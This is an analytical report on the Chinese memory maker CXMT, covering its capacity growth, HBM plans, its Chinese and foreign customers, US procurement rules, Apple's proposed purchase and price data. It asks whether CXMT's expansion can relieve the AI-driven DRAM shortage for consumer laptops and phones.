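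The bank worries most that AI companies are building data centres for customers they don't have yet. It cites a forecast that most consumers won't use AI for much beyond searching, summarising and translating in the short term, and some businesses are already switching to cheaper AI. AI companies also finance part of their building through complicated off-balance-sheet arrangements, so trouble in financial markets could quickly reduce chip orders.

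The bank also thinks Chinese companies have been able to establish themselves in the market in a way that earlier newcomers could not. In past booms, the leading makers raised output when a newcomer threatened to enter, which limited the rise in prices. This time prices have kept rising even as supply has grown.

A 51% fall in prices would require much more than CXMT's expansion. Supply would have to be about 24% larger relative to demand than in the baseline if the elasticity is 0.3, and about 43% larger if it is 0.5. CXMT's entire growth between 2026 and 2028 adds only about 5.5% to world supply, and the bank's baseline presumably already includes some of that. Most of the fall in this scenario would therefore have to come from AI companies buying less memory.

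## Who buys CXMT's memory

CXMT sells nearly all its memory in China. Overseas sales, not counting Hong Kong, made up 3% of its revenue in 2025, or about $260 million, according to prospectus figures reported by Yicai. In August 2026 TrendForce noted that CXMT had won orders from a few international customers but still shipped mostly to Chinese ones. The memory from its new fabs will probably go mainly to Chinese companies too, at least for the first few years.

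But many of those companies export what they make. Flanders-China lists Xiaomi, OPPO, Vivo, Transsion and Lenovo among the electronics makers that use CXMT's LPDDR chips. Transsion sells most of its phones in Africa and South Asia, and Lenovo is the world's largest PC maker. The 3% also leaves out Hong Kong, where traders resell chips to the mainland and abroad. Foreign consumers therefore get more than 3% of CXMT's memory, perhaps much more, but its regional sales figures can't show how much.

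Memory that stays in China can also help buyers elsewhere. If Xiaomi buys a million chips from CXMT instead of Samsung, Samsung has a million more to sell to someone else. This helps only when CXMT's chips replace foreign ones. If a Chinese cloud company builds an extra data centre because CXMT can supply it, nobody else gets more memory. The chips Samsung no longer sells to Xiaomi go to whoever pays most, which in 2026 is often a data-centre operator.

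CXMT's focus on China is, on its own, a weak reason to expect little relief for consumers in other countries. How CXMT divides its wafers among phones, PCs, servers and HBM matters more.

### From phones to servers

Until recently CXMT was mainly a phone-memory company. LPDDR brought in 66% of its revenue in 2025 and DDR 32%. A person in the supply chain told Yicai in July 2026 that more than 30% of the Android phones sold in China, excluding Huawei's, contained CXMT memory. Others expected the figure to approach 50% soon. Both estimates are rough, and CXMT did not answer Yicai's questions about them.

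CXMT gained these customers partly because the three largest makers were moving capacity to servers and HBM, and partly because its own chips had improved. Its LPDDR5X runs at up to 10,667 megabits per second, the same speed as its rivals' mainstream flagship products.

In February, S&P Global (2026) thought consumer electronics, phones and some industrial products were most likely to absorb China's extra DRAM in the short term. Phone makers have since become weaker customers. Xiaomi, Oppo and Vivo have each cut their 2026 shipment targets more than once, according to TechRadar's *Global memory shortage forces top PC makers like HP and Asus*. TrendForce reports that CXMT has responded by reducing the share of phone memory in its output, and expects server memory to eventually become CXMT's largest product.

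The size of this shift is hard to measure because the two figures measure different things. The older figure, 66%, is LPDDR's share of CXMT's revenue, while Yicai's supply-chain source put LPDDR at more than 40% of shipments by July. LPDDR costs more than DDR, so its share of revenue would be higher than its share of shipments even if CXMT's mix had not changed.

Chinese server companies are buying more. ChinaTalk's May 2026 essay *Should the US Buy from CXMT?* names Alibaba Cloud, Xiaomi and Lenovo as customers whose orders already filled CXMT's fabs. Someone at an AI server company in Shenzhen told Yicai that the company used to buy its memory from Micron and had greatly increased its purchases from CXMT this year. CXMT still has to convince more server companies that its chips will run reliably for years, which takes long testing.

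The whole market also appears to be shifting toward servers, which TrendForce estimates account for 60% to 65% of it now and will account for 70% by 2027. *The United States' Accelerating Memory Chip Crunch*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, cites a wider range of 50% to 70% for data centres' share of all memory chips made in 2026. If CXMT's sales come to resemble the market TrendForce expects, only about 30% of its memory will go to PCs, phones and everything else.

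### The HBM plan

CXMT also wants to make HBM, and wafers used for HBM can't be used for standard DRAM. The Korean outlet MK reported that CXMT plans to allocate 20% of its output, or 60,000 wafers a month, to HBM, according to Zuhair's *China’s Largest Memory Manufacturer, CXMT, Plans to Allocate a “Large Chunk”*. Newsquawk's *China's CXMT plans to mass-produce 12-high HBM next year* cites ET News, another Korean outlet, for roughly the same share. According to that report, CXMT would begin mass production in 2026 with stacks of eight chips and move to stacks of twelve in 2027.

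Chinese AI chip designers need CXMT's high-bandwidth memory (HBM) because US export controls keep them from buying it from the Korean makers. Huawei, the most important of these designers, has relied on HBM that it bought from Samsung and stockpiled before the controls took effect. Zuhair thinks the supply of HBM now limits Huawei's output of AI chips more than the supply of processors does.

CXMT has been slow to deliver HBM3. It had given Huawei samples by October 2025 and planned large-scale production for 2026, according to DIGITIMES's *CXMT, Huawei align on HBM3 ahead of China's 2026 AI memory leap*. Mujtaba, in *China’s Premiere Memory Maker Hits HBM3 Roadblock*, then reported a delay that would force Huawei and others to find HBM elsewhere or postpone their next products. By July the target for large-scale production had moved to the end of 2026.

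In September CXMT reportedly began making small quantities of HBM3E, an improved version of HBM3. SentiSense's *China's CXMT Starts Small-Scale HBM3E Production* calls this "risk" production, which means a company runs wafers before it has finished proving that the process works. Alibaba's chip unit T-Head and the AI chip designer Cambricon were testing the memory in their processors and hoped to use it in products as early as 2027.

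SK Hynix began mass-producing HBM3E in 2024, so The Investor puts CXMT about two years behind. That understates the gap, because it compares CXMT's trial quantities with SK Hynix's mass production. SentiSense puts the gap at three to five years.

*The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (Downing, 2026) reports that no Chinese company was making HBM in volume as of 25 November 2026. Huawei was shipping HBM under its own name without disclosing who made it. CXMT is an obvious candidate, but Huawei could also be using its stockpile or another supplier. So far, HBM has not taken up a fifth of CXMT's wafers.

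Analysts disagree about what CXMT will make at its Shanghai fab, which should supply most of the company's growth by 2028. MS Hwang says in Counterpoint Research's *CXMT’s blockbuster debut in Shanghai sets stage for next test* (2026) that the fab is for AI chips, including HBM. ChinaTalk expected it to make mostly standard DRAM and little for AI. KrASIA's sources expected a mix of both.

Hwang's account is two months newer than ChinaTalk's and comes from a firm that has studied the site, so it deserves more weight. But CXMT doesn't have to choose between HBM and standard DRAM yet. ChinaTalk explains that a fab can switch wafers from HBM to standard DRAM mainly by changing the masks, the patterned plates used to print the circuits. Switching towards HBM is harder because it also requires chip-stacking equipment. A company that installs this equipment can therefore switch in either direction,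 though it loses money whenever the equipment is idle.

CXMT would probably earn less at first from HBM than from standard DRAM such as DDR5. ChinaTalk estimates that about 60% of the stacks have to work before HBM becomes more profitable, and cites estimates that CXMT would not get past 40% until the end of 2026.

CXMT has other reasons to go ahead with HBM. Chinese AI companies have few other places to buy it and might pay well above the world price, and the government wants a domestic supply. CXMT can also afford the losses. Its profits from the DRAM shortage give it more resources to expand into HBM (Wang, 2026, *CXMT cashes in on the DRAM shortage*). ChinaTalk suggests that CXMT might respond to high DDR5 prices by cutting its HBM allocation from 20% to about 15%, but even in this optimistic case it would still have a large HBM programme.

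### What HBM would leave for standard DRAM

If CXMT carried out the reported plan, it would give up 60,000 wafers' worth of DDR5 every month. On the G4 node, with 80% of the chips working, that is enough memory for nearly six million laptops with 16 gigabytes each.

The 2028 forecast appears to cover CXMT's whole capacity, so it should already include wafers used for HBM. HBM would therefore leave less of that total for ordinary buyers without lowering the total itself. The forecast does not give a split between HBM and other memory.

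The table shows how many wafers a month would remain for standard DRAM at the end of 2028, and the change from 320,000 in 2026. The 2026 figure includes all of CXMT's wafers, but nearly all of them are for standard DRAM because CXMT still makes so little HBM.

| CXMT's total capacity in 2028 | No HBM | 60,000 wafers for HBM | 20% for HBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 600,000 (October forecast) | 600,000 (+88%) | 540,000 (+69%) | 480,000 (+50%) |
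| 490,000 (Counterpoint's slower schedule) | 490,000 (+53%) | 430,000 (+34%) | 392,000 (+23%) |
| 390,000 (tool ban, no stockpile) | 390,000 (+22%) | 330,000 (+3%) | 312,000 (−3%) |

In most of these cases, buyers of standard DRAM would still get much more than they do today. But if export controls stop the Shanghai fab early, a 20% allocation to HBM would use up all the growth. Better nodes could offset some of this.

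Servers would then take part of what remains after HBM. Suppose that phones, PCs and other consumer products now get 70% of CXMT's wafers, or 224,000 a month, and that their share of its standard DRAM falls to half by 2028. Both shares are guesses, because CXMT does not publish the split. Even if CXMT reached 600,000 wafers a month, consumer products would get only 240,000 after 20% went to HBM, 7% more than today. In this example, CXMT would nearly double its capacity but use almost none of the increase for consumer products.

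### PC makers outside China

HP, Asus and Acer began using CXMT's memory in notebooks in the summer of 2026. The Japanese newspaper Nikkei reported in August that several large PC makers had finished qualifying the chips around the middle of the year. Qualifying a new supplier's memory means testing for months whether it works reliably in a particular computer. According to TechRadar's account of the Nikkei report, the three companies used the chips in only a few models, none of which they sold in the United States.

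The PC makers seem to have been more afraid of their existing suppliers than of the US government. An executive at one company told Nikkei, "We dare not source too much from CXMT at this moment." A PC maker that offends Samsung, SK Hynix or Micron during a shortage could lose far more memory than CXMT could replace.

CXMT was giving priority to Chinese customers such as Huawei and would not promise foreign buyers any memory beyond the current quarter. Its prices were no lower than Samsung's. A supply-chain manager who works with HP and Asus said the companies simply did not want to neglect a source that might become important later.

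These August reports are the latest on the three companies, and the Wall Street Journal's sources supported them for HP and Acer. Dell is further behind and was still evaluating CXMT's chips that month, according to Akhter (2026) in *The True Cost of Cheap Chips*.

Foreign sales could grow once CXMT has more to sell. In September it said it was open to customers around the world, according to TrendForce's *CXMT Starts LPDDR6 Mass Production at 12,800Mbps* (2026). Han (2026) reports in *Apple is only the test* that CXMT and the flash maker YMTC also want to sell to North American cloud companies. If CXMT wins those customers, its exports will rise, but laptop buyers will benefit little.

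### Apple's request

Apple wants to use CXMT's memory in devices it sells in China. It could then send more of the memory it buys from other suppliers to the United States (MacRumors, *Apple in Talks to Buy Memory Chips From Chinese Makers*, 2026). In June 2026, Apple asked the US Commerce Department for an assurance that the department would not add CXMT to the Entity List. The law does not require Apple to get permission to buy standard chips, although *Apple wants US approval to buy chips from CXMT* (Constantin, 2026) describes this as a request for approval.

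By August, Apple had held early talks with CXMT and was testing its memory for devices across Apple's range, including iPhones and MacBooks. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick then told the Wall Street Journal that the Trump administration was "not in favor" of the plan and that he had told Apple so.

Lutnick has little power under the present rules to stop Apple buying memory from CXMT, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Why the US cannot stop Apple buying Chinese memory chips*. An American company needs a licence to share product information with CXMT, and a chipmaker would need that information to make a custom part. Apple can buy CXMT's standard memory without a licence.

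It is unclear how much this limit would inconvenience Apple. *Apple tests CXMT memory chips for iPhones and MacBooks amid shortage* (2026) reports that the company might have to redesign parts of its products to fit standard chips, but Apple's chief operating officer, Sabih Khan, said that "there isn't a lot of customization" in its memory. Khan is in a better position to know, although Apple has an interest in making the purchase sound simple.

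In late August, Han's sources thought Washington might let the purchases go ahead around a meeting between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, expected on 24 September. Neither Apple nor the US government has since announced an approval or a purchase agreement, so Lutnick's opposition remains the latest official position.

While CXMT's fabs are full, it could fill a large Apple order only by selling less memory to its present customers. Fifty million phones with 12 gigabytes each, an illustrative number for a year of sales in China, would need about a tenth of what CXMT could make annually from 320,000 G4 wafers a month at 80% yield. Apple's American customers might benefit, but Xiaomi or Lenovo would then have to buy more from Samsung, SK Hynix or Micron.

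### US rules on buying from CXMT

No US rule bars ordinary companies from buying standard CXMT chips. Current restrictions apply mainly to defence purchases, and a wider ban on federal purchases starts in December 2027.

| Rule or list | Dates | Who has to comply | What it means for CXMT's memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon list of Chinese military companies (Section 1260H) | CXMT added January 2025; listed again June 2026 | No private buyer | A warning to buyers and the basis for other rules |
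| Section 805 procurement ban | 30 June 2026 | Defense Department, its contractors and their suppliers | Keeps listed companies out of defence purchases |
| Section 5949 procurement ban | From December 2027 | Federal agencies and companies that sell to them | Phases out products containing CXMT or YMTC chips |
| Commerce Department licensing | In force | US companies that share product information with CXMT | Custom chips need a licence; standard chips do not |
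| Entity List | CXMT not on it as of August 2026 | US exporters | Would restrict exports to CXMT, not purchases from it |

According to CXMT's legal complaint, as described by Reuters reporters Pan and Dey, the Defense Department first put the company on the Pentagon list in January 2025. In February 2026 it published a notice removing CXMT but withdrew the notice the same day, and in June it listed the company again. Some reports from February therefore describe CXMT as cleared, which is out of date.

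The Pentagon listing blocks defence contracts but does not restrict commercial sales, according to The Next Web's *Chinese memory maker CXMT sues Pentagon to get off US list*. The listing became more important on 30 June 2026, when the Section 805 ban took effect. TechInsights' *Compliance Monitor Commentary* (2026) warned then that defence contractors and their suppliers faced tighter deadlines for checking their hardware.

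The federal ban is broader. In the defence act for fiscal year 2023, Congress restricted government purchases of CXMT and YMTC components (Sobolik, *Trump Administration Strikes Big Blow*). *Letter to Apple CEO Tim Cook re PRC Memory Producers*, from Senator Schumer's office, dates the start of the phase-out to December 2027. As of August 2026, the government had not finished the detailed purchasing rule, according to the Japanese company TIMEWELL (2026).

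This ban could also affect ordinary buyers. A PC maker that sells the same laptop to consumers and government agencies will have to keep CXMT's chips out of the government version, and it might find it simpler to keep them out of both. Zuhair, in *The U.S. Moves Once Again to Ban Chinese Memory*, expects manufacturers to find it hard to use Chinese memory while the government bans it from its own machines.

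CXMT sued the Defense Department on 28 August to get off the Pentagon list. It says it makes chips for civilian use and has no ties to the Chinese military, according to The Standard's *Chipmaker CXMT sues Pentagon over Chinese military company designation*. Three weeks earlier, a federal judge had temporarily stopped the department from enforcing its listing of WuXi AppTec, a Chinese drug-services company, after finding factual flaws in all three of the government's reasons, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026). That ruling shows that a company can win such a case, but the facts about CXMT are different. Even if CXMT won, the 2027 ban would probably remain, because Congress imposed it separately.

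Congress may also add restrictions. In July the chair of the House China committee, John Moolenaar, and other lawmakers asked for a ban on imports of Chinese memory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Lawmakers want US government to ban memory chips from China*. A ban would affect far more buyers than the present rules do. Lawmakers were also considering a national-security investigation of CXMT, possibly through the annual defence bill, according to 황 (2026) in *美의회, CXMT 국가안보 조사 추진⋯"국가안보 시한폭탄"*. They had not decided whether it would happen or what it would cover.

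The executive branch has been more hesitant, and held off adding CXMT and more than 100 other Chinese companies to the Entity List, according to a Reuters report cited by AppleMagazine. Listing CXMT would not forbid Apple to buy its chips, but the heavier restrictions would make CXMT a less dependable supplier.

### The arguments for and against buying

CSIS returned to the question on 19 November with *Between a Rock and a Hard Place* (Williams, 2026), which describes American companies that need conventional DRAM as caught between short-term needs and longer-term considerations. Their need is clear, since memory costs have already raised the prices of Dell and HP computers. The disagreement is about how much Chinese memory would help them and what the United States would risk by using it.

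ChinaTalk makes the fullest case for American companies buying from CXMT. It accepts that they would get little memory at first, because Chinese customers have long-term contracts and would still come first. It argues that the main benefit would be bargaining power, which might persuade the three largest makers to accept lower margins or return to fixed-price contracts. ChinaTalk estimates that this could make the coming price increases 5% to 15% smaller, but says the number is very rough.

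The PC makers' experience in August counts against the idea that buyers can use CXMT to bargain with other suppliers. They qualified CXMT but kept quiet about it for fear of angering Samsung and the other memory makers, and a company can't use an alternative supplier to bargain if it is afraid to mention it. Apple may be an exception because it buys so much memory, and smaller companies could become bolder once CXMT has chips to spare.

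CXMT already sells everything it makes, so new American customers would not increase the world's supply of standard DRAM unless their orders led CXMT to build more fabs or use fewer wafers for HBM. The "naive" calculation mentioned by ChinaTalk, that access to the American market could increase this supply by more than 25%, is therefore misleading.

The case against buying from CXMT is partly about security. Sobolik argues that Chinese chips could give Beijing hidden access to American systems, or that Beijing could cut off the supply in a crisis. The danger from a cutoff would be small while American companies buy little from CXMT, but would grow if they came to depend on it. ChinaTalk considers heavy dependence unlikely because it expects export controls to keep CXMT's technology behind its rivals' and Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron to keep making standard DRAM.

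Critics also object that American money would help CXMT develop HBM for Chinese AI. This argument was stronger before CXMT became so profitable. As long as CXMT can sell every chip at Samsung's prices, an American customer mostly replaces a Chinese one. American purchases would help CXMT more in a future glut, when it might otherwise have trouble selling its memory.

Apple's engineering help could benefit CXMT more than its money. ChinaTalk acknowledges that Apple's engineers would help CXMT make its chips more reliable, and that some of the improvements would carry over to HBM. But it doubts that this would matter much, because Chinese phone and cloud companies already make similar demands. Apple's approval would also reassure other customers, which is one reason a bipartisan group of senators asked Apple in July to rule out Chinese memory everywhere.

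The senators don't think Apple could confine CXMT's chips to China. In the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Shaheen, Banks, Schumer, Colleagues Demand Apple Reject Chinese Military-Linked Chips* (2026), they argue that once a part has passed Apple's tests, Apple could use it worldwide with a single purchasing decision. They also doubt that the chips would save Apple money, citing analysis that CXMT sometimes charges more than its competitors, according to a press report republished by Senator Banks's office (2026).

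ChinaTalk favours allowing CXMT's memory in products for the Chinese market, with the option of withdrawing permission later. This seems reasonable while the shortage lasts, since American companies would be buying too little to depend on CXMT. Withdrawing permission would be harder in 2028 if CXMT had memory to spare by then and American companies had already designed it into their products.

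## What buyers have paid for CXMT memory

In 2026, buyers have paid about as much for CXMT's memory as for its rivals', and some of CXMT's largest Chinese customers have paid more. CXMT helped push prices down in 2024, but memory supply exceeded demand at the time.

### Shop prices

The most direct comparison, from late July, is in Tom's Hardware's *Chinese CXMT DRAM doesn't look like the budget savior many were expecting*, which reports prices that an X user found on JD.com, a Chinese shopping site, for a 64-gigabyte DDR5 server module. The module cost 18,999 yuan ($2,805) with CXMT chips, 2.2% more than the 18,595 yuan ($2,745) it cost with Samsung or SK Hynix chips. Samsung's own module of the same size and speed cost $2,425 on Amazon in the United States.

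Tax probably explains why the American price is lower. Chinese shop prices include 13% value-added tax, while American shops add sales tax at the checkout. Without value-added tax, the Samsung or SK Hynix module on JD.com cost about $2,430, almost exactly the Amazon price.

These were single listings for a server part, but the pattern is much the same for ordinary PC modules. Tech4Gamers' *China's RAM Prices Nearly Match Global Market as 32GB DDR5 Crosses $500* found a 32-gigabyte kit on JD.com for 3,629 yuan (about $530), close to what Corsair and G.Skill were charging. It notes that Chinese brands often use CXMT's chips. In August, Khullar's *Lexar lists 32GB DDR5 memory with homegrown Chinese chips* (2026) reported a price of 3,999 yuan ($592) for 32 gigabytes of Lexar's memory.

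At the Computex trade show in June, several module brands told Mujtaba (2026, *CXMT's 'Cheap' DDR5 Is a Myth, Memory Vendors Tell us at Computex*) that CXMT's DDR5 cost them almost as much as its rivals' did, so they don't seem to be keeping savings from cheap chips. They bought from CXMT because it had chips to sell and offered easier terms. The largest makers were demanding full payment to secure extra supply and penalising customers who refused.

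Even if CXMT offered a discount, shoppers might not get it. The Next Web notes that Corsair could buy CXMT's chips for less and still sell its modules at shortage prices. Module makers have profited from the shortage. Longsys, which owns Lexar, earned 10.6 billion yuan in the first half of 2026, according to Yicai's *China's Listed Memory Chipmakers Swing to Over CNY100 Billion Profit* (2026).

Prices were still very high in the autumn. The figures below come from People's Daily Online for Shenzhen, *DDR5-6000 64GB×2枚組はさらに値上がりし55万円に* (佐藤, 2026) for Tokyo, and *DDR5内存价格飙升六倍，AI概念推高高端内存售价* (薄荷糖的夏天, 2026) for the United States.

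| Date (2026) | Place | Memory | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late October | Huaqiangbei market, Shenzhen | 16 GB of DDR5 | 1,400–1,600 yuan (about $205–235) |
| Early November | Akihabara, Tokyo | Two 16 GB modules | Only one model under 60,000 yen (about $375) |
| Early November | Akihabara, Tokyo | Two 64 GB DDR5-6000 modules | 550,000 yen (about $3,400) |
| Black Friday | Micro Center, United States | 64 GB DDR5-6000 kit | $1,499.99 |
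| Black Friday | Micro Center, United States | 64 GB DDR5-5600 kit | $1,299.99 |

None of these checks separates CXMT's chips from other makers', so they can't show whether CXMT was charging less by then. Prices in these checks stayed high in a year when CXMT's capacity grew by about a quarter. A 64-gigabyte kit like the ones at Micro Center had cost $209 to $245 between autumn 2024 and summer 2025.

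CXMT could do little to lower the price of the most expensive item in the table, because an ordinary 64-gigabyte PC module needs 32-gigabit chips and CXMT's largest DDR5 chips hold 24 gigabits.

The Shenzhen prices were slightly lower than before, by 20 to 50 yuan, but not because of new supply. Sales had dropped by 20% to 30% since the start of October because many customers were waiting for lower prices. Some dealers needed cash and sold stock at a loss, even as the memory makers kept raising their prices. By 11 November, contract prices in China were higher than spot prices, according to 鉅亨網, a Taiwanese financial news site.

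### What CXMT charges its large customers

CXMT was still offering some discounts at the start of 2026. Industry sources cited in The Korea Herald's *CXMT halves DDR4 prices as YMTC gains ground in NAND* said it was selling DDR4, the generation before DDR5, at about half the market rate. The standard 8-gigabit DDR4 chip had reached $11.50 by the end of January, so half price would have been $5.75, still more than four times the chip's price a year earlier.

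These discounts can't have covered much of what CXMT sold. Wang and colleagues estimate that its average price in the first quarter was only 5% to 10% below that of the three largest makers. If it sold DDR4 at half price and everything else at the market rate, DDR4 made up no more than about a fifth of its sales. This gap overstates the discount on comparable chips, because the larger companies sell more of the expensive server memory. CXMT's average price had risen by 63%, 68% and 57% in three successive quarters, to 4.3 times its earlier level.

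By the summer, CXMT was charging some customers more than Samsung did. Reuters reported on 24 July that CXMT had been raising the prices it charged Huawei for months and had refused Huawei's demands for relief. In June, CXMT ordered engineers from SiCarrier, a toolmaker with close ties to Huawei, to leave its research cleanrooms in Hefei. SiCarrier's executives attributed the order to the power struggle between CXMT and Huawei, according to two people familiar with the matter. Several other Chinese companies complained to the industry ministry that price rises by CXMT and YMTC had delayed their products.

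Two people told Reuters that CXMT was charging more for a 64-gigabyte server module than Samsung, whose price was about $1,240, but they would not give CXMT's exact price. All of Reuters' sources were anonymous, but their account fits the JD.com listings and what the PC makers told Nikkei in August.

A large Chinese company that couldn't get enough modules from Samsung at $1,240 each could still save money by paying CXMT's higher price. Modules on JD.com cost more than twice Samsung's price that month.

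Some customers have made long-term commitments to CXMT. In July, ByteDance, which owns TikTok, signed a five-year agreement worth more than $7 billion, and Tencent signed one worth over $3 billion in June.

### Why CXMT has little reason to undercut its rivals

Suppose that at $48 a chip, buyers want 110 chips a month but chipmakers worldwide can produce only 100, nine of them from CXMT. If CXMT cut its price to $40, it would still sell nine chips and would take in $72 less a month. Its own customers would save money, but everyone else would keep paying $48, because the other 91 chips would be just as scarce.

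Now suppose CXMT builds a new production line and makes five more chips. Five more orders are filled, but another five remain unfilled, so no seller needs to cut its price. If CXMT made 12 more chips instead of five, two would have no buyer at $48, and the price would start to fall.

In practice, makers facing unfilled orders usually raise prices until some buyers give up, so even five extra chips would make the next increase smaller. The earlier estimate that CXMT's expansion could lower prices by 10% to 16% in 2028 assumes that prices can adjust freely. But long-term agreements cap the price of about half of all purchases, and extra supply mainly lets those buyers get more of what they order.

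The backlog of orders also looks too large for CXMT to clear. Wang and colleagues expected DRAM supply to fall short of demand by a high single-digit percentage in 2026 and a low- to mid-teens percentage in 2027, even after counting the new capacity at CXMT and its rivals. If CXMT went from 320,000 wafers a month to 420,000, it would add only about 3% to world supply, assuming each wafer held the same amount of memory.

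CXMT could easily afford to charge less. At its third-quarter gross margin of 89.5%, it could halve all its prices and still have a margin of about 79%.

The Chinese government could conceivably order CXMT to cut its prices, a possibility that Tom's Hardware also raises. State investors own a large part of the company, and the ministry warned in April that it would crack down on hoarding meant to drive up prices. But such an order would mostly help the Chinese companies that buy directly from CXMT. Module makers and shops could still charge the public as much as people were willing to pay.

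### How CXMT helped lower prices in 2024

Fan and Li attribute the 2024 fall in DRAM prices to a surge in DDR4 supply. DDR4 was then CXMT's main product, and the company roughly doubled its monthly wafer output between early 2024 and early 2025. The contract price of an 8-gigabit DDR4 chip fell 35.7%, from $2.10 in July 2024 to $1.35 in late November, according to TrendForce. The price of a 16-gigabit DDR5 chip fell only 16.1% over the same months.

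This difference suggests that the extra Chinese chips helped push prices down. Weak demand for computers and phones hurt prices for both generations of memory, but they fell more than twice as far for the generation in which CXMT was expanding fastest. Customers moving to DDR5 could also explain some of the difference.

EMSNow's *Buyers Focus on Inventory Reduction* reports that TrendForce expected prices of LPDDR4X, an older type of phone memory, to fall by 5% to 10% in the last quarter of 2024, which it attributed to CXMT's rapid expansion. TrendForce expected prices of the newer LPDDR5X, whose supply had not grown much, to stay stable.

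CXMT could have this effect because buyers didn't need all the chips on offer. Demand for phone memory had dropped by more than 30% in one quarter, and phone brands were holding back orders in the hope of lower prices. TrendForce's *Weak Demand Outlook and Rising Inventory and Supply Pressure DRAM Prices Down* (2024) describes high stocks at some buyers and sellers. The industry also had spare capacity. Evertiq reports that TrendForce expected some production lines to switch from flash memory to DRAM and thought some HBM capacity might return to standard DRAM.

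CXMT needed customers, and its gross margin was negative that year. The market was like the one in the example above where makers produce 112 chips for 110 orders. A company that must find buyers for the last two chips has a strong reason to undercut its rivals.

The cheap memory did not last. In early 2025, I-Connect007's *Passive Buyer Strategies Drive DRAM Contract Prices Down Across the Board* reported a forecast that standard DRAM prices would fall a further 8% to 13%, with DDR4 again falling more than DDR5. Samsung then stopped making some DDR4, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Samsung Electronics Halts Some DDR4 Production*. Caixin Global (2025) traces the later price surge to production cuts by the top suppliers, followed by demand from AI data centres and fears that DDR4 would disappear. The 8-gigabit chip that cost $1.35 in late 2024 cost more than eight times as much by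 January 2026. The glut that CXMT helped create therefore probably made the later DDR4 shortage worse.

To lower prices in the same way again, CXMT would need chips it couldn't sell at the going rate. Weak sales of PCs and phones are no longer enough to cause this. Shipments of both have fallen by about 20%, and Shenzhen's dealers have unsold stock, yet contract prices keep rising because memory makers can use the same wafers for server memory. CXMT is also moving towards server memory. A repeat of 2024 would require data centres to buy less memory, or the whole industry's supply to catch up with their demand.

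### From chip prices to laptops and phones

A laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory needs eight 16-gigabit chips. At TechRadar's DDR5 prices, those eight chips cost about $70 in October 2025 and $384, or $48 each, in September 2026. 鉅亨網 reported a slightly higher September price of $50 a chip, after nine monthly rises in a row.

A PC maker with a good long-term agreement probably pays less. At the average price of all DRAM in the third quarter, 16 gigabytes would cost about $240, compared with roughly $60 a year earlier. The extra cost per laptop is therefore between $180 and $315. If, for illustration, the manufacturer and the shop together add 20% to their costs, the buyer would pay about $215 to $380 more.

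At the same average price, 8 gigabytes of memory for a phone would cost about $120, up from about $30. A company that sells a phone for $200 can't absorb an increase of about $90.

The price rises at Dell and HP may not yet reflect the full increase in memory costs, because manufacturers build with memory they bought months earlier. 蘇 (2026), in *記憶體漲價潮再起 DRAM、NAND第4季同步上漲*, reports that TrendForce expected fourth-quarter laptops to contain more of the expensive memory, which would hurt sales. Phone makers had used up their cheap stock and were making fewer phones. Some PC brands were considering GDDR6, an older type of graphics memory, to save money, although its makers were cutting production.

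The same delay will apply when chip prices fall, so shoppers would have to wait a few months for cheaper laptops.

Chip prices were still rising at the start of December. 第一财经's *机构：北美CSP追加订单驱动，第三季度DRAM产业营收季增24.5%* (2026) reports that TrendForce expected contract prices of standard DRAM to rise 10% to 15% in the fourth quarter. That would add another $24 to $58 to the cost of the laptop's memory.

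TrendForce expects smaller DRAM price increases in 2027, according to EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026). It forecasts increases of 5% to 10% in the first quarter, 3% to 8% in the second and at most 5% in each of the last two. Together, these would leave prices 8% to 31% higher at the end of 2027 than at the end of 2026. Counterpoint expects prices to stabilise around mid-2027.

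Even if CXMT offered a discount, it could change these figures only modestly. If it charged 10% less than its rivals, a PC maker would save $24 to $38 per laptop. GamesRadar+'s *It won't fix the RAM crisis* argued in August that CXMT was unlikely to turn to foreign markets soon enough to make much difference to laptop prices.

### How CXMT could help people who never buy its chips

American consumers are most likely to benefit from CXMT indirectly, by getting foreign chips that its Chinese customers no longer need. Direct purchases of CXMT memory are likely to stay limited. Barbora Valockova, a researcher at Singapore's Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy, told Fortune that adoption of Chinese memory would probably be selective and politically contested, especially in the United States.

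The JD.com comparison supports this argument, though it is bad news for anyone hoping for cheap Chinese memory. If a module costs the same before tax in China and the United States, the two countries are probably one market, and extra memory in either should lower the price a little in both.

ByteDance's agreement is worth about $1.4 billion a year. At Samsung's July price, that would buy about 1.1 million 64-gigabyte server modules, which hold as much memory as 4.5 million laptops with 16 gigabytes each. The agreement frees that much memory for other customers only if ByteDance would otherwise have bought the modules from Samsung or SK Hynix.

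Government policy also affects how many foreign chips become available. Reuters reports that the authorities have asked CXMT to put domestic customers first, and that state-owned companies face restrictions on buying foreign memory. When a state-owned company first switches from Samsung to CXMT, it leaves more of Samsung's memory for other buyers. Its later purchases from CXMT don't free up any more if the restrictions would have kept it from buying from Samsung anyway.

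PC and phone makers also have to outbid cloud companies for any chips that become available. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) estimates that memory will account for 47% of large cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and 68% in 2027, while their total spending rises by half. Their spending on memory would therefore more than double in a year, partly because of higher prices.

CXMT's expansion has probably already helped a little in this way. On Nomura's figures, it will add 70,000 wafers a month during 2026, equivalent to just under 2% of the world's memory. Under the illustrative elasticities used earlier, prices would be roughly 4% to 6% higher without that growth, and the $1,500 kit at Micro Center would cost about $1,560 to $1,590. Shoppers could not notice a saving that small after a sixfold price rise, but CXMT's new fabs could make it larger.
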